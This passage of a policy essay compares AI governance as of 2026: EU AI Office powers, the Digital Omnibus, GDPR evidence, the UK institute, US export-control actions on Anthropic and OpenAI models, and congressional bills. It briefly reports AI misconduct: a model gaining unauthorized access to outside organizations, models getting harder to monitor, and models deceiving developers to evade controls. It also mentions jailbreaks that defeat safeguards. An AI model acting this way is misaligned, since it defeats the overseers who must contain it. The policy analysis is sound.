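On August 2, 2026, the Office gained three main powers over these companies. It can demand information, evaluate a model directly (including its source code), and require a developer to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

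Companies have some protection against arbitrary use of these powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules that let a company see the Commission's file and respond to preliminary findings before the Commission fines it. Officials can also end a case by making a company's promises legally binding, which is usually quicker than litigation.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's approach had been very cooperative until then. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor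 a model after release.

The Office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Many had published little or nothing about their training data. Copyright is a legitimate part of the Office's job, but it has nothing to do with catastrophes. Supporters of a US agency justify it by the size of a possible disaster, and an agency with the Office's mandate would be much broader than that argument supports.

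Officials have since focused on OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and on an Anthropic model that gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. The Office also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

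This is the advantage of legal powers. When a company's first answer is inadequate, the Office can insist on a better one.

It has been slower to act on the answers. A Commission spokesman warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. By December 6 the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against either company, though Bloomberg's sources expected some that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, which also reports the Commission's reply. By then California, which has no AI agency, had sued OpenAI.

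Lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to either incident, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Office, the world's most powerful AI regulator, has no authority over the year's most important AI accidents. A US law would have to cover testing explicitly to avoid the same gap.

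So far, the Office has imposed paperwork and some uncertainty on frontier developers, but has not blocked or fined any of them. The powers that would do more damage if officials misused them are still untested.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, before much of it had taken effect. The amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly changed the rules on uses of AI.

| Part of the AI Act | Before the Omnibus | After it |
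|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Banned practices | Eight | Ten, from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties of model makers | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) admits that the burden was "heavier than expected" because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to check them. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only makes a machine more convenient doesn't count as high-risk. It also weakened a duty to train staff in AI and extended some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones.

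The two new bans cover AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. In January the Commission had begun investigating the social network X over such images from its chatbot, Grok. The law was meant to simplify the rules, but it also added some in response to a scandal. The critics had predicted this, although few of them would defend the banned products.

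The Office also gained sole responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company makes both, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including law enforcement, border control and some financial services. Without the change, a company with one chatbot might have had to deal with authorities in many of the EU's 27 countries. In this case, a bigger central office probably means less work for the companies it oversees. However, people hired to study catastrophic risks may spend their time on ordinary complaints about chatbots, and the Office's safety team has only 38 people.

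The Omnibus was more a sensible correction than another source of instability, but it came very late. It took effect on July 27, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. Suppose one maker of hiring software had spent €200,000 to comply on time while its rival did nothing. At 8% interest, spending the money 16 months early would have cost it about €21,000. If the eventual standards require something different, it may have wasted the whole €200,000. Either way, it would be tempted to wait next time.

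Companies had some warning of the delay, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, but they couldn't be sure which date to plan for until negotiators reached a deal in May. The original mistake was to set a deadline before anyone had written the standards. The Commission first proposed tying the new start date to when the standards were ready, with a final limit of December 2027, but legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but if the standards are late again, Europe may keep extending its deadline, as the American space office has done.

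The episode is also evidence that regulation does not always accumulate. European legislators reduced a burden less than two years after the original law took effect, while Congress took decades to speed up the NRC. But the European legislators acted before they had much evidence of what the rules would achieve, and in response to complaints from the businesses that would have had to follow them.

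### What the AI Act was expected to cost

The best-known estimates of compliance costs date from 2021 and cover only high-risk systems. For a typical system costing about €170,000, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying it to cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's price. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for designing and checking its products) could pay €193,000 to €330,000 to create one.

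*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated a far larger total, €31 billion over five years for the European economy, and predicted that the law would cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which is affiliated with ITIF, and relied on a study for the Commission which found that compliance could add 17% to the cost of an AI system.

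Some of the CEPS researchers who worked on that study at the Brussels think tank objected that he had misread it. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems at companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. The Commission expected only 5 to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Reducing the €31 billion in proportion gives roughly €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. This is a rough guess, because high-risk systems may cost more than average, and some companies will pay lawyers just to confirm that the rules don't apply to them.

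None of these figures covers the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later. For a large developer, the paperwork is probably a minor expense. Twenty employees at €200,000 each would cost €4 million a year, or 0.04% of revenue for a company with €10 billion in sales. Delay or a forced withdrawal would cost much more, but the Office has not yet caused either. The same paperwork would be a major expense for a small company, so the 30 companies facing questions about copyright may have more reason to complain than OpenAI does.

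### What happened to apps after GDPR

Europe has one precedent whose effects have been measured much better, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It took effect in May 2018 and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using people's personal data. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave. In the following quarters, the number of new apps fell by half.

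The drop in new apps is the more worrying result, because products that nobody attempted are rarely measured. How much the drop matters depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. Suppose 100,000 new apps usually appear in a quarter and 100 become very popular. If developers could predict which 100, a new burden would mostly eliminate the other 99,900, and users would lose little. If success is close to random, halving the number of launches would leave about 50 very popular apps.

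Janssen and colleagues think it is hard to predict which apps will succeed. They built a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, then compared the long-run market with and without GDPR. In the model, the law reduced both app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third.

The study's main weakness is that it lacks a good comparison group. The Play Store is global, and GDPR applies to any app offered to Europeans, so researchers can't simply compare regulated apps with similar ones that the law didn't affect. Other things also changed at about the same time. In August 2018 Google began requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android, and in November it extended this to updates, which may have led some developers to give up. The timing makes GDPR a likely cause of much of the fall, but I am less sure that it caused all of it.

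The one-third loss also doesn't account for any privacy people gained. The law was partly meant to drive out apps that made money by selling users' locations, even if they were popular.

Other research found that GDPR helped large companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, sites were using 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

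GDPR is a better guide to the AI Act's rules on how AI is used than to its duties for frontier models. GDPR applied to millions of businesses, including people who wrote apps in their spare time, while a frontier law might cover five or ten companies that can easily afford lawyers. The main lesson for Congress is that an agency that began with frontier developers and later extended its rules to every business using their models could cause losses like these, mostly to people who never got as far as launching a product.

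### A British institute without powers

The UK founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the government's science and technology department. The institute has no legal powers, but it has more expertise than the EU Office. By 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as the EU Office's safety unit. It can pay its technical staff well above ordinary civil-service salaries.

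A developer that cooperates gives the UK's AI Security Institute access to a model, often before release. Staff measure what the model can do, for example by asking it to break into a simulated computer network. They also try to get around its safeguards. They then tell the developer what they found and publish some of the results. In late 2024 the institute and its US counterpart, now called CAISI, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. The institute doesn't certify models as safe, and a developer can release a model whatever the tests show.

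This work has produced information that a regulator would need. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute says it found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, in every system it tested. But they were becoming harder to find. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Developers can use such findings to fix their models, and they have good reason to cooperate because the institute does skilled testing for them at public expense.

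The institute also provides a counterexample to mission creep. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, although they also added a team on criminal misuse. No statute fixes these limits, so a later minister could remove them as easily as these ministers set them.

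### Where cooperation runs out

Developers decide what the institute sees and when. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that Google DeepMind was the only main developer that had given the institute any early access. The tests of late 2024 were a clear improvement, but they came a year after the companies' agreement.

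The institute is also poorly placed to learn about accidents inside companies, because it can't demand a list of incidents, as the EU has done, or compel a company to hand over its records. Developers with something to hide are the most likely to refuse testing, so a voluntary system may mainly inform the government about companies it is less worried about.

The Labour Party promised to fix part of this before it won the 2024 election. Its manifesto proposed binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ministers later said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the new Trump administration, and that they worried regulation might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By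 June they were considering a wider bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year.

A narrow bill gave way to diplomacy, the hope of investment and a much larger argument about copyright. Nothing in this history suggests that ministers had concluded the institute didn't need powers. Arguments like the one over copyright are a familiar problem for anyone who wants a small AI agency. Each group with a complaint about AI wants its own clause, so the bill that can pass may be a broad one.

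A much smaller bill could still help. It could require frontier developers to give the institute access to models before release and to report serious incidents, without letting the institute block a launch. This would delay developers little if the law set a short testing period. But because the institute had its own containment failure in the summer of 2026, a law that gave it more powerful models to test would also need to hold it to strict rules for containing them.

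## White House review of AI models without a statute

Like Britain, the United States has a testing institute that can't give developers orders. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and it persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. It did this without a new agency or a new law, so critics can't assume that blocking an agency would keep the government from intervening.

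### The path to the June order

Trump began his second term in January 2025 by revoking President Biden's main order on AI. In December he issued an order aimed at preempting state AI laws, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes as a forerunner of the June 2026 order. In March 2026 the White House set out its plan for federal legislation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes it as a plan to override state laws and promote innovation "without new regulatory bodies".

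The policy shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, a model so good at hacking that the company shared it only with selected partners. In late May the White House invited AI executives to see Trump sign an order on such models, then abruptly postponed it. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls that draft nearly identical to the order Trump signed on June 2. But in a change that mattered a lot to developers, the final order asked for up to 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in the draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

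The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get early access to it.

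The 30 days come before the partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer than that. If a developer used the whole period and then gave its partners a two-week preview, it would launch about six weeks after handing the model over.

The order states that nothing in this section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from using the section as legal authority for such a requirement but leaves their other powers intact, so it is much narrower than a promise not to restrict models.

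Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objected on June 8 that the order relied on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days, even though participation was voluntary.

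### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, to a limited group. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

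Anthropic published its statement the same day, and a US official confirmed the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The reasons for the order are much less clear. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other companies' models could find them too. But in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, unnamed officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

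The two sides also disagree about the hours before the letter. A senior official accused Anthropic of not taking the government's concerns seriously. A source close to the company replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to pull Fable within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. All these sources spoke anonymously and had reasons to blame the other side. Even the official's version is troubling, because it makes the company's attitude part of the reason for the ban.

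The government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, an article in The Jerusalem Post, cites a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters had seen. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Commerce kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

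### GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. On June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI confirmed that the government had requested this and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the group included around 20 companies and that the government had approved their participation.

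The details of the request are less certain. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) names two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, but relies on a single unnamed source. It describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

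OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes a company blog post complaining that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Altman accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

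By July, the government was reportedly deciding regularly which organizations got restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously made those choices themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the approval program, called Gold Eagle. The account comes from CNBC, which cited two people familiar with the matter, and the White House says that participation is voluntary.

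Gold Eagle is the least certain part of this history, but it is plausible because the June order already gave officials a role in choosing partners, and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged sharing its list.

### Is it licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime. But the government now sets the standard for a model and decides who can use it early and when the public can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, he argues, every developer knows what might happen if it refuses a request.

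The June order added indirect pressure on developers to take part. According to hightechir's newsletter essay *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the test is secret, so a developer must approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help choose the early customers, so a developer that stays away may lose business to one that takes part.

The White House has a reasonable legal reply. No statute or order requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, and the June order says it doesn't authorize such a requirement. Conner calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of that passage. The action contradicts the spirit of the passage, but Commerce used separate export powers that the order did not limit. Commerce also acted after Fable's release, so the ban was more like a product recall than a refused licence.

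The word "licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 release better, since OpenAI had a finished model, wanted to sell it and waited for officials to agree. The strongest evidence of licensing is the letter to Anthropic, because it refers to future releases and Commerce explicitly reserved the right to reimpose controls. For those two companies, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and July. The term is harder to justify for the whole industry, because no developer is known to have refused a request and the consequences of refusing are unknown.

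Dean Ball, whose 2024 essay warned that a small AI office would expand, thought lawyers should prepare to challenge the government. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes him predicting that courts would eventually decide the issues, though national security would make the cases difficult. Ball also hoped to argue that the constitutional protection of speech might cover these systems because they are *language* models. He didn't think winning in court would rule out all AI regulation, partly because he would regulate the companies instead of their models.

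In a separate dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for assurances that the military would not use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

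### What the informal system costs

In the two known delays, the public lost Fable 5 for 18 days and waited at least 12 extra days for GPT-5.6. If each model was worth $50 million a day more to its users than the older models they could still use, the delays cost them $1.5 billion. This estimate is only illustrative, and it doesn't subtract the damage from any attacks the government prevented. But it shows that a few officials without an agency could cost the public far more than any AI regulator's budget.

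Uncertainty is probably the heavier burden. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators, but still lost the model three days after release. It had gone through much of the inconvenience of a licensing review without getting a licence, whereas a drug company that wins the FDA's approval gets some security and can expect officials to give reasons if they later change their minds.

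Anthropic argued that recalling a model whenever its safeguards had one narrow flaw would halt all new frontier releases. It had an obvious interest in saying so. But it also suspects that no developer can make safeguards perfect. If that is right, officials could find a similar reason to withdraw almost any model, which would give them almost as much discretion as the hypothetical Hold Rule.

Large developers know more about the rules than small ones do. Officials finished the voluntary framework by August 1 but did not publish it. Stan reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that the White House showed it to a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's release and argued that the government should also develop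 such a framework openly (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare) that it was unclear which models the framework covered. He also asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to new American models.

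Few small companies are likely to build a model that meets the NSA's threshold soon, so the secrecy may not have harmed them much yet. Developers that publish their models' weights have the most reason to want the rules in advance, because they can't withdraw a model if officials object after release. Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will shape regulation to keep out rivals, but here they may gain an advantage simply because officials invited them to the meeting.

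A developer also has no clear way to appeal. The June order says it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. The main export control law exempts most decisions from the usual court review of agency action, although a company can still argue that a decision violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead, and probably got its models back much sooner than a lawsuit would have ended. But a company with fewer customers and no contacts in Washington might not get daily meetings with the White House.

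### CAISI's small part

CAISI would be the obvious place for expert review. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that had agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not require any public account of the tests.

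The June order gave the most important decision, which models to cover, to the NSA. NIST's director is to be consulted on the framework, but is not among the officials the NSA must consult on that decision. There are good reasons to involve the NSA, since it employs many hacking experts and can handle classified information. But it is also an intelligence agency that uses software flaws for spying, and it has much less practice than NIST at agreeing on public standards with companies.

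CAISI would struggle to do the job with its current resources. Its $15 million budget is roughly a sixth of what Britain's institute has. The budget would pay for about 60 people at the cost per employee that California estimated for its AI staff, leaving nothing for computers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. The Congressional Research Service notes that the June order relies on existing funds and leaves open which organizations should do the technical work and with what resources.

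Niskanen expected officials to want bigger budgets. Here the government took on a large new role but kept its main civilian testing body small. The burden on developers grew because officials used more power, and a legislator watching only the budget would have missed that growth.

### A FINRA for AI

One alternative to a government agency is a private watchdog funded by the industry. A July 2026 plan proposed one modeled on FINRA, as has Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A private body could pay salaries closer to market rates than CAISI can, and hire experts faster. Supporters also hope it would stay lean.

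Private ownership has clearly not kept FINRA small. It employs about 4,000 people to oversee roughly 3,300 brokerage firms, and it spends more than $1 billion a year. It has more staff and spends more than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its size isn't proof of mission creep, though, because much of it reflects the work of monitoring billions of market events a day.

Critics complain more about FINRA's accountability. Hester Peirce, later a commissioner at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued in a 2015 paper for the Mercatus Center that FINRA was no longer a real self-regulator, because the industry didn't control it, and that it also was not subject to many of the checks that apply to a government agency. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision. Others have found FINRA too weak.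 Its own review in 2009 concluded that it had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud.

An AI version of FINRA would cost the companies little. Seven developers could fund a $50 million budget, more than three times CAISI's, for about $7 million each. The greater worry is that the companies would have influence over the watchdog, because losing one of its seven funders would remove a large part of its budget. FINRA depends little on any single broker for its income. Congress could make the payments compulsory, but a public body would still have to supervise the watchdog.

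### The September Accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the pact only "a start".

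The White House later announced deadlines for the promises, saying on December 3 that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before anyone has settled what they should check. The EU made a similar mistake with its rules on high-risk AI, though a month's gap will do far less damage.

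The Accord is the lightest oversight in this history. It has no legal force, and a company that breaks it faces no fine. It places little burden on companies of this size, which already test their models heavily. But auditors may hesitate to criticize a developer that chooses and pays them, and the public has no right to see the results.

It could also be the start of something larger. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, and The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board's power would depend less on its size than on whether it could ask a company to delay a model and whether the company would feel free to refuse.

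### A limited statute or no gatekeeper

Supporters of a statute can argue that the United States already has a gatekeeper and lacks only rules for it. Anthropic, which lost the most from the government's actions, still wants officials to be able to block unsafe models if they follow a "transparent, fair, clear" process set by statute. Conner wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override, whichever legal power officials use. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects that outsiders have no way to tell.

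Libertarians can draw the opposite lesson. An administration that promised to free AI companies from bureaucracy was helping to choose their customers within 18 months, under an order that disclaimed any power to license. Libertarians can reasonably doubt that officials with licensing power would be more restrained. The informal system also let officials drop a bad decision quickly, as they did with Fable in less than three weeks. A permanent agency might have needed hearings to do the same, and its staff would have had a reputation to defend.

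I think the evidence favors a statute with strict limits, though it comes from only one administration, and one on bad terms with Anthropic. The disclaimer in the June order failed because the order gave nobody any rights. Limits in a statute have held better. The space office, for example, has obeyed a statutory ban on issuing most passenger-safety rules for 22 years.

But a new law would help developers only if it also restricted the older powers. If Congress created a review process and left export controls as they are, the government could still force a developer to withdraw a model that had passed the review, just by sending a letter. The statute would have to make its own process the only way to take a model away from American users, perhaps with a brief emergency exception that a court must approve within days. One way to judge the bills to replace informal review is by whether they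 do this.

Congress could also restrict export controls without creating an agency, which many libertarians would prefer. This would have kept Fable on sale to Americans and made it easier for OpenAI to refuse the request. But the government would then have no lawful way to stop a model that was too dangerous to sell. If officials believed a model was that dangerous, they would probably try to stretch another old law to cover it.

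## The agencies proposed in Congress in 2026

Several proposals in Congress would replace the White House's informal reviews with a public body inside the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026. The mildest rely mainly on disclosure and private evaluators, while the strictest would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The first detailed draft came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their Great American AI Act combined rules for frontier developers with measures on fraud, education and data centers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On July 23 they introduced the frontier rules separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that this took only seven weeks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four other sponsors,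 two from each party.

Stricter proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from two House Democrats and a Republican. Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published in October.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main duty or power | Who would check the models | State laws |
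|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI, under a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Large developers publish safety frameworks | CAISI oversees evaluations | No state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | New Under Secretary of Commerce | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Private auditors and IVOs | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
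| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department | Government can block a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Private evaluators registered with Commerce | Overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in Commerce | Government can block dangerous models | IVOs | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in Commerce | Advanced models need approval before release | IVOs | Stronger state laws survive |
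| SAFE AI Act (draft) | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws survive |

### How the July bill tried to stay narrow

The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below them.

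| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over three years | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
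| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, both over three years | Hire an IVO to assess its safety measures |

The new office could raise these thresholds but never lower them, which rules out the kind of expansion Dean Ball feared from SB 1047's movable threshold. But if computing gets cheaper and the office leaves the threshold at 10^26, more companies will still cross it each year. Some of them could be small, because the bottom tier has no minimum revenue.

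The raise-only rule also prevents sensible corrections. The bill requires officials to consider how efficient training has become, but greater efficiency would usually be a reason to lower the threshold, because developers could then build a dangerous model with less computing. Only Congress could extend the bill to cover models below 10^26, which include most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The bill gives the office 180 days to write three sets of rules. They would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, explain how to license IVOs, and define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this authority "narrow". It is narrower than a general power to regulate AI, but it goes further than California's law, which lets each developer decide what its own framework requires.

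The July bill covers near misses better than California's law. It makes losing control of a frontier model a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in if the models involved were above the threshold. The bill also covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft left these out, though it didn't require actual harm either.

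### Emergency orders

The strongest power in the July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe are the same as California's (more than 50 people or $1 billion). The model must also contribute to the catastrophe by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

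The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary view of the evidence and last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days from that request to decide. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. A model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before the first renewal.

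Anthropic would have had more protection under this bill than it had against the June letter about Fable. An emergency order must describe what makes the model dangerous and state what would end the restriction. Commerce must send the order to Congress within three days.

But no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, unless the developer claimed that the law was unconstitutional. An 18-day ban like the one on Fable could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence.

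The government would bear the burden of proof only at the department's own hearing, where the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints would judge the Secretary's order. A court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a reasonable but mistaken order would probably stand.

The bill restricts the older powers the administration used in June. It makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, can limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If Commerce used export controls for that purpose, the developer could sue.

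This protection has gaps. Officials might still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from China. An informal request, like the one to OpenAI about GPT-5.6, would be hard to challenge because a company that agrees has no order to contest. Neither the protection nor the Secretary's emergency power covers models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If one of those models seemed dangerous, officials would have strong reason to go back to export controls, and the bill wouldn't prevent them from doing so.

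### Could officials stretch the word "acceptable"?

Critics can point to vague phrases in the July bill that might let a small office become strict. For example, IVOs must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model would bring its users $20 billion in benefits over a year and a disaster would cost $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of disaster, the expected damage is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% it is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet reliably tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, so the result would depend heavily on who did the assessment.

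This standard is still less open-ended than the NRC's ALARA rule, because a developer whose model passes doesn't have to add protection when protection becomes cheaper. The July bill also sets no fine for failing the standard. It penalizes a developer for refusing an assessment or missing a report, but a developer that rejects the IVO's advice mainly faces an unfavorable published report and attention from officials.

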